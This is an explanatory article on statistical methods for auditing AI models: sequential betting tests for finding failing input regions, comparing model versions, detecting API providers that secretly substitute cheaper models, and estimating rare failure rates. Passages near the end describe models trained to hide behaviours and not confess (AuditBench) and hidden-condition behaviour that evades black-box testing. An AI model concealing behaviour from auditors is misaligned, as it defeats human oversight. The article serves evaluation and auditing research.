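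Zhou and colleagues prove that the two nulls become exact opposites as $m$ grows without limit, provided the strategy is "asymptotically consistent". A strategy is asymptotically consistent if, whenever a failing region exists, it eventually selects only regions that fail the standard. The nulls become opposites because any strategy can settle on failing regions only if one exists, and a consistent strategy will do so if one exists. Passing the audit would then show that the model has no failing region.

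Some bandit and active learning methods have this property, and so does random sampling combined with a good enough model of where failures occur. But the property only describes what happens eventually, so an auditor can't use it to judge whether 40 queries are enough. On average, only two of 40 random queries would come from a region with a prevalence of 5%.

### Four ways to place the bets

The simplest of the four test statistics is the likelihood ratio (LR) in the worked example. The auditor chooses a margin $\delta$ and always bets on a pass rate of $q-\delta$:

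$$E_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{p(Y_k;\, q-\delta)}{p(Y_k;\, q)},$$

where $p(Y;\gamma)$ is the probability of result $Y$ when the pass rate is $\gamma$. The margin was 33 percentage points in the example, and a poor choice can waste much of the evidence.

LR-UI, named after universal inference, the general method it uses, replaces the fixed rate with an estimate based on earlier results. Zhou and colleagues take a weighted average of many possible pass rates below $q$, giving more weight to those that would have made the most money so far. The bets therefore become bolder if the auditor finds a region that fails often.

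Each query in a sound region tends to reduce the auditor's wealth, so both statistics do worse if the auditor needs time to find a failing region. For instance, after 20 queries in regions that pass 95% of the time, an auditor betting on a 50% failure rate would typically have a wealth of about 0.0002. If they then found a region that passed half the time, they would need about 40 more queries to reach a wealth of 20.

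SR-LR and SR-LR-UI deal with this by dividing the starting money among many gamblers, each of whom begins at a different query. (The "SR" refers to Shiryaev and Roberts, who developed the idea for detecting sudden changes.) The test statistic is the gamblers' total wealth,

$$E_t^{\text{SR}} = \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j\, E_{j:t},$$

where the shares $w_j$ add up to 1 and $E_{j:t}$ is the wealth from a stake of 1 unit placed at query $j$. If 250 gamblers had equal shares, the one who began just as the auditor found the failing region would start with only 0.004. But that gambler would have no earlier losses to recover, and would typically need about 30 queries to reach 20 instead of 40.

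### Why a model can't pass early

The auditor can reject the model's null at any time, but no valid test can usefully reject the auditor's null before query $m$. Zhou and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose a test had more than a 5% chance of passing a model before query $m$ when the strategy wasn't going to find a failing region. A second audit could select the same regions up to query $m-1$, then find a failing region and stay there. The results before query $m$ would look the same in both audits, so the test would pass the model equally often before that query. But the auditor's null is true in the second audit, so the test would make a Type I error more than 5% of the time.

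The auditor therefore starts a separate bet at query $m$ that the pass rate is above the standard, so passes make money and failures lose it. This bet is slow to pay off when the standard is high. With a standard of 83%, even the boldest bet needs 17 passes in a row to reach 20, so if $m$ were 40, a model couldn't pass the audit before query 56. Two failures in a row could be enough to reject the model's null if the auditor had bet boldly on failure.

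Zhou and colleagues suggest a larger $m$ when the stakes are high or the failing region could be rare. One could also set $m$ to the number of test cases a typical user would try before trusting the system. In their simulations, the methods compared similarly when $m$ was 10, 40 or 70.

### Altered results on science questions

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level questions from the GPQA benchmark: 187 on chemistry, 142 on biology and 119 on physics. Zhou and colleagues simulated whether the model answered correctly, so that they knew where it was weak. The standard was 85% accuracy, and biology and physics always met it. Chemistry accuracy was 25% to 40% in the worst version, depending on the education level of the question, and 50% to 75% and 60% to 77% in two milder versions. A fourth version had no failing region. The researchers ran 100 audits per setting, each with up to 250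 queries.

The adaptive auditor had no subject labels for the questions. It converted their text into embeddings and retrained a small set of neural networks after every result to predict where the model would fail. If it predicted that some region with a prevalence of at least 5% was below the standard, it tested there. Otherwise, it explored the half of the questions where low accuracy seemed most plausible.

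SR-LR-UI detected failing regions more often than the other three statistics. Spreading the starting points helped when the bets could adapt, but made little difference when the pass rate in the bet was fixed. An auditor who knew the failing region from the start could reject the model's null after 15 to 25 queries.

The adaptive auditor did much better than stratified sampling, which spread its queries evenly over the known groups. It also did better than an auditor that used 30 extra results to learn where to look and then stopped learning. Both of these alternatives often passed models that had a failing region.

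The comparison is somewhat unfair to stratified sampling, because its results all went into one e-process. If a model answered 65% of chemistry questions and 90% of biology and physics questions correctly, queries spread evenly across the three subjects would pass about 82% of the time, only just below the standard. The wealth gained on chemistry would mostly be lost on biology and physics, which is another form of dilution. An auditor who already knows the groups could track wealth separately for each.

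When the model had no failing region, none of the methods reported one, and all of them usually passed the model. This is reassuring, but chemistry accuracy in that version was 92% to 96%, and false alarms are most likely when a model only just meets the standard. The adaptive auditor needed considerably more queries to pass the model than the weaker auditors did. Zhou and colleagues consider this a good sign, because an auditor that is better at finding low-scoring groups should need more evidence before it passes a model.

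### Clinical notes

The second experiment used real errors from a language model that had extracted information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. Human experts had extracted the same 28 categories of information from each note, giving 2,268 comparisons. The model agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last substance use. Agreement fell below the 83% standard in 11 of the 28 categories.

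The researchers ran 40 audits per method, each starting with 20 random comparisons and using at most 400. SR-LR-UI again did best among the adaptive tests, and only an auditor told in advance which categories were weak needed fewer queries. The adaptive auditor had no list of weak categories but still sampled them more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled.

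Zhou and colleagues found similar results when they simulated a classifier's errors on photographs of birds. The GPQA and clinical experiments provide little evidence about finding a region as rare as the one in the audit of 64, because chemistry made up 42% of the GPQA questions and the weak categories made up 39% of the clinical comparisons.

### What a rejection leaves open

Rejecting the model's null shows that at least one of the regions the auditor sampled is below the standard. Zhou and colleagues state that the test doesn't estimate the failure rate or identify the worst region. The final wealth can't serve as an estimate either, because it depends on how the auditor bet and how quickly they found the weakness. In the clinical audit, a rejection wouldn't show whether the problem was high-priority patients, mental health or something the two had in common.

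The model's null is also easier to falsify than it looks, because the set of all failed inputs can count as a region. In the clinical data, this set was 12% of the comparisons, so the model's null was false before the audit began. A rejection is still informative because the auditor had to choose where to sample before seeing the results, which requires some ability to predict where the model fails.

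The guarantee also requires each input to be a random draw from a large enough region. But according to the paper's appendix, the auditor in the GPQA experiment usually chose the single question with the lowest predicted accuracy. An auditor who did this could win money on a group of difficult questions too small to count as a failure mode. If a language model writes the tests, a rejection applies to the mix of inputs it produces, and the region might be much rarer among real users' inputs.

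Two audits of the same model may also stop at different points. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), a paper on sequential model evaluation, warns that this can make results harder to reproduce unless researchers tightly control the randomness. Publishing every query, bet and result in order would at least let others check the wealth calculation.

### Keeping a separate wealth for each region

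To identify failing regions, the auditor can run one e-process per region. In the audit of 64 regions, they could bet on a 12% failure rate against the null hypothesis of 2%. Each failure then multiplies a region's wealth by 6, and each pass multiplies it by about 0.90. If the auditor reports a region only when its wealth reaches 64/0.05, or 1,280, the chance of any false report stays below 5%.

If the auditor made 30 queries in every region and checked the results only at the end, this method would be worse than an ordinary test. It would need six failures to flag a region, compared with five under the Bonferroni correction, so the chance of catching the failing region would fall from 29% to 14%.

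The benefit comes from stopping early. Suppose the auditor drops a region when its wealth falls below 0.2, which takes 15 passes if there are no failures, and otherwise keeps querying it until its wealth reaches 1,280. This finds the failing region about 80% of the time, using about 1,500 queries on average and rarely more than the budget of 1,920. The two-stage audit succeeded 64% to 68% of the time, but the e-process benefits here from betting on exactly the right failure rate.

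Several failing regions can make the threshold less strict. The e-BH procedure, the e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts $K$ e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $r$ for which

$$E_{(r)} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha r},$$

and reports the top $r$ regions. With 64 regions and a false discovery rate of 10%, a region that stands out alone needs a wealth of 640. If eight regions stand out together, each needs only 80.

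### Why adaptive queries cause trouble for Benjamini–Hochberg

When the auditor divides queries among regions based on earlier results, the regions' p-values are no longer independent, even if the model's results are independent across regions. A lucky run in one region can change how many queries the others receive. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) points out that this can create negative dependence, so the usual Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee no longer applies.

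Jamieson and Jain (2018), in *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control*, use p-values that remain valid whenever the auditor stops. Their method queries the region with the highest upper confidence bound among those it hasn't yet reported, then applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the p-values at a stricter level. In simulations, it did substantially better than uniform sampling and a form of successive elimination.

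*A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (Xu, Wang and Ramdas, 2021) shows that e-BH controls the false discovery rate without such an adjustment, however the auditor chooses queries, whenever they stop, and however the regions' results are related. To keep the false discovery rate to 5% across 64 regions, an auditor would have to run Benjamini–Hochberg at about 1% by the paper's formula, even if the regions' results were independent, but could run e-BH at the full 5%. In the paper's simulations, e-BH did at least as well as Jamieson and Jain's method when both used the same sampling rule.

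The guarantee doesn't depend on the sampling rule, so an auditor could follow a hunch, or let a language model choose the next region, without invalidating the reports. A poor rule would only waste queries. The auditor still needs a list of regions and a valid bet for each.

### Letting the evidence choose the next query

An obvious rule is to query the unreported region with the largest wealth. This can neglect a failing region that happened to start with a few passes. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, instead adapt Thompson sampling. For each region, their procedure, e-PS, calculates the average growth per query,

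$$\hat m_k = \frac{\log E_k}{n_k},$$

where $E_k$ is the region's wealth and $n_k$ its number of queries. It then uses this growth rate where ordinary Thompson sampling would use the failure rate.

Once the procedure reports a region, it stops querying that region, so the region's wealth stays fixed. Reported regions therefore continue to meet the e-BH threshold whatever happens elsewhere, and the auditor never has to withdraw a finding. If the auditor kept querying a reported region, its wealth might fall back below the threshold.

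Lin and colleagues simulated 50 hypotheses, each with a 10% chance of being a real effect. The procedure found substantially more of the real effects than uniform sampling with the same budget. It also generally beat the rule of following the largest wealth, by a margin that grew over time. In a second test, which used real ratings of 140 jokes, it found more of the jokes with a negative average rating than either alternative. The false discovery rate stayed below its limit in both tests.

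They also prove a lower bound on the number of queries that any such method needs. For the audit of 64 regions, with an 80% chance of finding the failing region and a 5% false discovery rate, the bound is about 540 queries, and all but about a dozen of these go to the sound regions. Better sampling rules can reduce the number of queries an audit takes, but the auditor still has to use most of them to rule out regions where nothing is wrong.

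These bandit methods start with a fixed list of regions and choose which one to query next. Online false discovery control, of which α-investing is an early example, handles hypotheses that arrive one at a time and requires an immediate decision on each. It therefore suits an audit in which a person or a language model keeps proposing new regions.

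## How can an auditor find where two models or versions differ?

The most efficient way to compare two models is to send both the same prompts and look at the cases where one fails and the other passes. This is useful when the standard is another model, such as last month's version, the model before fine-tuning, or the model a provider claims to be serving. Several methods can detect that a model has changed, sometimes with a few hundred prompts. Finding which prompts the change affects is much harder, and the studies behind these methods didn't measure how often the methods would catch a change confined to one small region of the input space.

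### Why send both models the same prompts?

Suppose an auditor sends the same 500 prompts to an old and a new version of a model. The old version fails on 60 of them (12%) and the new version on 80 (16%).

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 410 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 10 | 50 |

The versions agree on 460 prompts, which provide no evidence about which version is better, so McNemar's test uses only the other 40. If the versions were equally good, each of those 40 prompts would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would be only 0.2%. If the auditor instead treated the results as two separate samples, the standard error of the 4-point difference would be about 2.2 points, and the p-value would be 0.07.

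Testing both versions on the same prompts removes the noise from one version happening to get harder prompts. The standard error falls to about 1.25 points. An auditor who used different prompts for each version would need about three times as many to reach the same standard error.

The benefit depends on the versions tending to fail on the same prompts. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on only about 10 prompts instead of 50, only one would fail on about 120, and the standard error would return to 2.2 points.

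Two versions can also fail equally often but in different regions. If the 40 disagreements had split 20 to 20, the new version might still have got worse in one region and better in another, and the auditor would see this only by sorting the disagreements by region. Some pairs will disagree even if nothing has changed, because language models often give different responses to the same prompt. The auditor can estimate how many disagreements to expect by chance by sending the prompts to the old version twice.

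### Detecting a change without locating it

Sometimes the auditor doesn't need to locate the difference. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with providers that charge for one model but answer a share of requests with a cheaper one. No single response can reveal this substitution, and if the provider picks those requests at random, the substitutions aren't concentrated in any region of inputs.

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask a model factual questions near the edge of its knowledge, where its answers, including its repeated mistakes, can serve as a fingerprint. Their method detected all 155 model substitutions they tried and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. In simulations, it detected 95% of substitutions when only 15% of requests went to the substitute. When they tested 28 real services, seven gave answers inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer.

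Other methods look for any change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sends an arbitrary input and monitors the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs only the output text and searches for "border inputs", on which even a small change to the model noticeably changes the output. It costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method of this kind.

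These methods could detect an update that made a model worse at converting calendars even if none of the test inputs involved calendars, presumably because retraining on one topic slightly shifts a model's probabilities on others. But they wouldn't show that calendars were the problem. They could also miss a filter the provider had added for one topic, because the model's responses to the test inputs would stay the same.

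### Betting on a shift in behaviour

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for whether one chosen behaviour, such as toxicity, has changed between two versions of a model. The auditor sends each prompt to both versions, and an automatic scorer scores each response for that behaviour from 0 to 1. The test accumulates evidence in an e-process, which is the running wealth of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

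A small neural network chooses the bets. It turns each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5, and trains on all the earlier results to give higher numbers to scores that are more typical of the old version. Each new prompt multiplies the wealth by

$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}},$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are the old and new versions' scores, $\phi$ is the network and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. If the network gives 0.2 to the old score and −0.1 to the new one, and the tolerance is zero, the wealth grows by 30%. If both versions have the same distribution of scores, $\phi(b)$ and $\phi(b')$ are equal on average, so the gambler can't expect a profit. A positive tolerance makes every bet slightly worse, which allows the distributions to differ by up to $\epsilon$ before the gambler can expect to gain. The auditor stops and reports a change once the wealth reaches 20, which limits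 false alarms to 5%.

Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small chat models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each during the process. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered version of Llama 3 8B in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered versions.

When both sets of responses came from the same original model, the betting test's false alarm rate stayed below 5%. For comparison, the researchers also ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, an ordinary test of whether two distributions differ, after every batch. It raised false alarms in 2 of 24 runs for two of the three models, while the betting test raised one false alarm in 24 runs for one model. These counts are too small to show much by themselves, but repeatedly checking an ordinary test is known to cause false alarms.

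Choosing the tolerance is difficult, but an auditor can base it on the measured effect of a change they consider harmless. Changing Llama 3's sampling settings gave a tolerance of 0.0038, and the test still detected all five versions that the researchers had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. One of these, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, had become more toxic than a version trained to refuse less.

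In a translation audit, the researchers set the tolerance equal to the effect of adding examples to the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected a switch to a better translation model in nearly all runs after 100 prompts. For the 70-billion-parameter version, adding examples helped so much that the tolerance became very large. The test then found no significant difference from a model whose average translation score was 55% higher.

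### Comparing simple features of the text

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach, comparing features such as length, sentiment and variety of vocabulary in two samples of text. It runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each feature and reports a change if any difference is significant after Bonferroni correction.

A sensitivity experiment used samples that mixed fictional reviews, news stories and tweets from two OpenAI models in different proportions. With 11,000 texts per sample, the combined test always detected a difference of 4 percentage points in the models' shares but never one of 3 points. With 22,000 texts, it always detected 3 points but never 2. These results may be unrealistically clear-cut, because the samples seem to have had many texts in common. Word count alone detected a 3-point difference in 97% of comparisons with 11,000 texts, so correcting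 for all the less useful features made the combined test less sensitive.

An auditor can detect a change from text features without learning what caused it. Dima and colleagues added text to Llama 3's instructions that told it to ignore the description that followed, which called it the happiest language model ever. In another version, the description called it the saddest. Both additions made Llama 3's book reviews less positive on average, and the test detected both changes with 3,000 reviews per sample.

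### Searching for differences context by context

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) presents a pipeline for describing and locating differences between two models as well as detecting them. Both models answer the same prompts, which are grouped into contexts using either existing categories or clusters of similar prompts. For each context, GPT-5 reads about 20 responses from each model and writes a hypothesis about how they differ.

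A cheaper language model, the discriminator, then tests the hypothesis on prompts not given to GPT-5. It receives one response at a time, with no label showing which model wrote it, and uses the hypothesis to score how likely the response is to come from the original model. The researchers measure success by the AUC, here the probability that a response from the original model scores higher than one from the altered model. Guessing would give 0.5. They apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% to all the hypotheses from a set of prompts, and a language model summarises those that pass.

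Many contexts can produce the same broad hypothesis, so the pipeline periodically prompts GPT-5 with the differences already found and instructs it to look for others. It also tests each hypothesis in other contexts, which helps show how localised a difference is.

The researchers applied the pipeline to three altered models. The table gives the average number of hypotheses that passed over three runs.

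| Alteration | Statements about values and personality (135 contexts) | Sentence completions (50 contexts) | Common misconceptions (15 contexts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The fact-editing results were the most surprising. One edit gave Tirana, the capital of Albania, as someone's place of residence, and the edited model often drifted into Albanian and Soviet politics. In one context, it described entertainers as political figures. The hypothesis describing this difference had an AUC of 0.88 in that context but only 0.56 elsewhere, so the difference was fairly localised. The edited model also seemed more likely to justify deception, although its answers to yes/no questions about its values had barely changed.

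The model without Harry Potter knowledge more often left sentences about real people and institutions unfinished or completed them wrongly. An auditor who used only the statements about values would have missed this.

A hypothesis can pass without being entirely correct, because it often combines several differences and the discriminator may need only one of them to tell the models apart. The number of hypotheses that pass also depends on the discriminator. For the edited model, an average of 29 hypotheses per set of prompts passed with the researchers' preferred discriminator, compared with 14 and 17 with two others.

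Pope and colleagues also planted differences by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personas, such as a Buddhist or a narcissist. The pipeline identified the persona in every run, even when none of the prompts were about that subject. Because a persona can affect answers to many kinds of prompts, this is good evidence that the pipeline can find broad differences but weak evidence that it can find localised ones.

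### Would these methods notice a change in one small region?

Suppose an earlier version of the model in the 64-region audit failed 2% of the time in every region, and the new version fails 12% of the time in one region and still 2% in the others. The overall failure rate rises by only 0.16 percentage points.

With pass/fail scores and the best possible bets, the betting test would need about 3,200 random prompts if the new version failed on every prompt the old one did, plus some others. Each new failure could almost double the auditor's wealth, so five would be enough. If the two versions' failures were unrelated, dilution would weaken the test much more, and it would typically need about 100,000 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.0038, the test is designed not to flag the change unless the region's failure rate rises above about 26%. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design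 the test for highly isolated changes.

Text features would do worse. The region holds 1.6% of prompts, so even if a different model answered all of them, the change would be smaller than any that Dima and colleagues' combined test detected. A wrong answer may also have the same length and tone as a right one.

The pipeline has a better chance if the region matches one of its contexts. GPT-5's input would then include two or three failures among the new version's 20 responses, and usually none among the old version's. But even a hypothesis that described these failures perfectly would have an AUC of only about 0.55. By Pope and colleagues' formula, an 80% chance of confirming it among 135 contexts would take about 2,400 judgements, and they used at most 400 per hypothesis. Confirmation would take far fewer judgements with a discriminator that gave all the sound responses the same score.

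These are calculations rather than measurements. None of the three studies planted a change in one small region and counted how often the method found it. The experiments with mixtures of text come closest, but the changed texts weren't confined to one topic. For future work, Pope and colleagues suggest using adaptive sampling to find localised differences, and Richter and colleagues suggest choosing more informative prompts.

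An auditor could already adapt the two-stage audit to search for "regressions", prompts that the old version passes and the new one fails. Each prompt would need two queries unless the auditor had saved the old responses. The auditor would also have to compare the number of regressions with the number of improvements, prompts that the old version fails and the new one passes. If both versions fail at random half the time in some region, about a quarter of the prompts there will show a regression and another quarter an improvement, even though the failure rate hasn't changed.

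Once the search had found the region, the auditor could send 100 new prompts from it to both versions. McNemar's test would then detect the rise in failure rate from 2% to 12% about 75% of the time if the versions' failures were unrelated, and 94% of the time if the new version failed on every prompt the old one failed on, plus others.

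## What do adaptively chosen tests say about failure rates, and about regions where nothing was found?

An adaptive audit usually finds a higher share of failures than users would meet, because the auditor deliberately tests where failures are likely. Weighting the results can correct for this if the auditor knows how likely each input was to be chosen. A region where 10 queries found no failures could still fail a quarter of the time. When failures are confined to a small region and results elsewhere give no sign of them, any search strategy needs more queries to find them reliably as the region shrinks.

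### Weighting the results

Suppose the auditor of the 64 regions already suspects the one with the 12% failure rate. They make 960 queries there and spread the other 960 at random over the remaining 63 regions. On average, about 7% of the test outputs will fail, although users would see failures in only 2.16% of outputs.

The standard correction is importance weighting. If $P(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ under the distribution that the auditor cares about, and $Q(x)$ is the probability that the auditor tests it, the estimated failure rate is

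$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)},$$

where $f$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. Results from inputs that the auditor tested too often therefore count for less.

| | Share of users' inputs | Share of queries | Weight | Expected failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect region | 1/64 | 1/2 | 0.031 | 115 | 3.6 |
| Other 63 regions | 63/64 | 1/2 | 1.97 | 19 | 37.8 |

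The weighted total is 41.4 failures in 1,920 queries, or 2.16%. Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate is less precise than one from 1,920 inputs drawn at random, because only half of the queries went to the regions that produce over 90% of users' failures. Its standard error is about 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for a random sample.

Concentrating the queries further makes the estimate very unstable. If the auditor sent 99% of the queries to the suspect region, only 19 would go elsewhere, and each failure among them would have a weight of 98. About two thirds of such audits would find no failures among those 19 queries and estimate the overall rate at roughly 0.2%. A single failure would raise the estimate to 5.3%. If the auditor never tested the other regions, no weighting could account for their failures.

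To prevent this, the auditor can draw a fixed share $\lambda$ of the queries from the ordinary distribution $P$, regardless of the results so far. No weight can then exceed $1/\lambda$, so if $\lambda$ is one tenth, no failure counts as more than ten.

The auditor can change the sampling distribution $Q$ after every result and still get an unbiased estimate, provided they record the probability of each draw and fix the number of queries in advance. An auditor who chooses tests by hunch or gets them from a language model has no such probabilities to record. Zhou and colleagues point out that classical active testing requires a sampling scheme specified in advance, which highly adaptive audits lack. The simplest solution is to estimate the overall failure rate from a separate random sample.

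In the two-stage audit, averaging the observed failure rates of the 64 regions would badly underestimate the true rate. The auditor drops every region that has no failures in its first 10 queries, so its observed rate stays at zero. A region with an early failure gets about 105 more queries, which bring its observed rate closer to the true one. The average over all 64 regions would be about 0.6%, less than a third of the true rate. The raw share of failures, about 2.5%, would be too high but much closer. The first 640 queries alone give an unbiased estimate, because the auditor planned them before seeing any results.

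### Why the worst region looks worse than it is

Even when every region gets the same number of queries, chance usually inflates the highest observed failure rate. If the true failure rate were 2% in all 64 regions and the auditor made 30 queries in each, the highest observed rate would average nearly 10%.

Reporting only significant results adds to the exaggeration. With 30 queries per region and a Bonferroni correction, the auditor reports a region only if it has at least five failures. The region with the 12% failure rate is therefore reported only when its observed rate is 17% or more, and the reported rate averages 19%. If the developer retested the region without changing anything, the failure rate would probably seem to have fallen.

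The exaggeration shrinks as power rises. In the two-stage audit, the region is reported only if 106 new queries produce at least about 9 failures, which they usually do. The average reported rate, based only on those new queries, is under 13%.

### Learning where rare failures concentrate

Importance weighting can also reduce the number of queries needed if most failures come from a small part of the input space. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used it to measure very low failure rates. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. An auditor would need about 10 million random queries to estimate such a rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value.

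The researchers turned nine school maths problems into templates and made about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They tested three fairly small models, taking a majority vote over several attempts at each version. The failures were highly concentrated. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On another template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures involved an area of 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

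Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to find such values. It starts with a uniformly random batch of versions and calculates how often each name or number appears among the failures, using importance weights. It then moves the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those frequencies and draws another batch. After ten rounds, they mixed uniform sampling back in, making up 10%, 30% or 50% of the sampling, and estimated the failure rate with importance weights.

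In the best case, Gemini on the template with 35 × 43, this method needed 156 times fewer inputs than uniform sampling for an equally narrow confidence interval. That result used a majority vote over 16 attempts. With four attempts, the method saved almost nothing, probably because more of the failures were one-off mistakes that could happen on any version. For every other combination of model and template, the reduction was at most about 17-fold. On a template where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were more spread out, the method saved little or nothing.

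The estimates could distinguish models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061%.

An auditor would probably save less than these figures suggest. The researchers tried many batch sizes and reported the most efficient ones, which an auditor couldn't identify in advance. Even with the smallest batches, ten rounds of 500 inputs would use more than twice the budget of the 64-region audit. The method would also gain little in that audit, because the failing region produces only 8.7% of all failures.

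### Moving effort between unfinished responses

A model can also fail on a prompt it nearly always handles well. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of such failures by reallocating sampling effort while the model is still generating its response.

Suppose the method starts 100 responses to one prompt, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few words, 96 look harmless and four look as though they might become toxic. The method resamples so that each group has 50 responses, discarding many of the harmless-looking ones and copying the suspicious ones. Each group keeps its total weight, so the 50 suspicious responses share 0.04, or 0.0008 each. The model then continues all 100. The method regroups them at later checkpoints, but if there were none, and ten of the suspicious responses and none of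 the others turned out toxic, the estimated probability of a toxic response would be 10 × 0.0008, or 0.8%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups, but bad groups can make it much noisier. In their test, a story prompt produced a toxic continuation about once in 80,000 responses. Grouping responses first by the model's internal representations and later by a toxicity score was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Using the toxicity score throughout was 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, probably because the first few words of a story reveal little about how it will end. Random groups were 0.18 times as efficient, so matching the precision of plain sampling would take more than five times as many responses. Uninformative groups add noise because the method still discards some responses and duplicates others, without directing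 more of the sampling towards failures.

These efficiency figures are rough because they depend on a reference probability based on only 13 toxic responses in about a million. But the general point also applies to regions of inputs, where an auditor who makes equal numbers of queries in groups of very different sizes will lose precision if the groups are unrelated to failure.

Every response comes from the original model, so an auditor can reuse the sample after widening the definition of a failure. Liu and colleagues tested this on another story prompt by lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling. The versions of their method that used internal representations estimated the new failure probability to within about 2%, while two methods that had learned to target the original threshold underestimated it by about 60%.

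### What do ten passes rule out?

When a region produces no failures, there is nothing to weight, but the auditor can still put an upper limit on its failure rate. A region with failure rate $p$ passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

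This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for samples of more than 30 patients, for surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For only 10 queries, the approximation gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%.

In the two-stage audit, the auditor drops about 52 of the 64 regions after 10 passes each. The auditor can then rule out failure rates above 26% in any one of these regions, but not the 12% rate they are looking for. Ruling out 12% would take 24 passes in a row. For a 95% chance that the bounds for all 64 regions hold at once, a Bonferroni correction would raise the bound after 10 passes to 51%.

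These bounds can't be combined to conclude that all 52 regions might fail 26% of the time. If they all did, the auditor would have expected about 135 failures in those 520 queries, not zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism. Pooling the 520 queries would give a bound of about 0.6%, which is too low because the auditor selected these regions for having no failures. Nearly all of them fail 2% of the time.

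*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using all the available information instead of a deliberately cautious bound. Suppose the auditor believed in advance that each region had a 1 in 64 chance of failing 12% of the time and otherwise failed 2% of the time. If a region then passes 10 tests, the chance that it has the 12% failure rate drops to about 1 in 186. This estimate is more useful than the 26% bound for deciding where to test next, but it assumes that every region fails at one of these two rates.

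### How long does it take to reach a hidden region?

By the same calculation, an auditor needs about $3/\epsilon$ random queries for a 95% chance of testing a region of prevalence $\epsilon$ at least once, because $n$ random inputs all miss it with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. That is about 190 queries for one of the 64 regions, and 30,000 for a region that holds one input in 10,000.

Adaptive sampling can't avoid this problem if there are no warning signs outside the region. Until a query lands inside, the results match those from a model without the failure, so they can't guide the auditor towards the region. Suppose the inputs are divided into $1/\epsilon$ regions of equal prevalence, and one region, chosen at random, contains a failure. Each query tests only one region, so $n$ queries have at most an $n\epsilon$ chance of testing the failing region. Any strategy therefore needs at least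 $0.95/\epsilon$ queries for a 95% chance of finding it.

An auditor with a complete list of the regions could do this by testing each one once, which takes about a third as many queries as random sampling. Without a list, the auditor may test the same region more than once. Either way, a region half as common takes about twice as many queries to find.

One query in the region may also not be enough to find a failure. If the region fails 12% of the time, random sampling needs about $3/(0.12\epsilon)$ queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure from it, or about 1,600 queries for one of the 64 regions.

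*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves a related result for models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition. If the condition holds for a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, any estimate of deployment risk from $m$ tests has, in the worst case, an expected error of at least a constant times $(1-\epsilon)^m$. This bound depends on how common the condition is in the tests, so the risk is greatest when the condition is rare in the tests but common in use.

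Adaptive methods need a signal to follow, such as a near miss or a slightly raised failure rate. In Kim and colleagues' method, a batch with no failures leaves the sampling probabilities unchanged, so the next batch is no better targeted than the last.

### How often do searches miss behaviours that are really there?

Researchers can measure this by training a hidden behaviour into a model and asking an auditor to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. An automated investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

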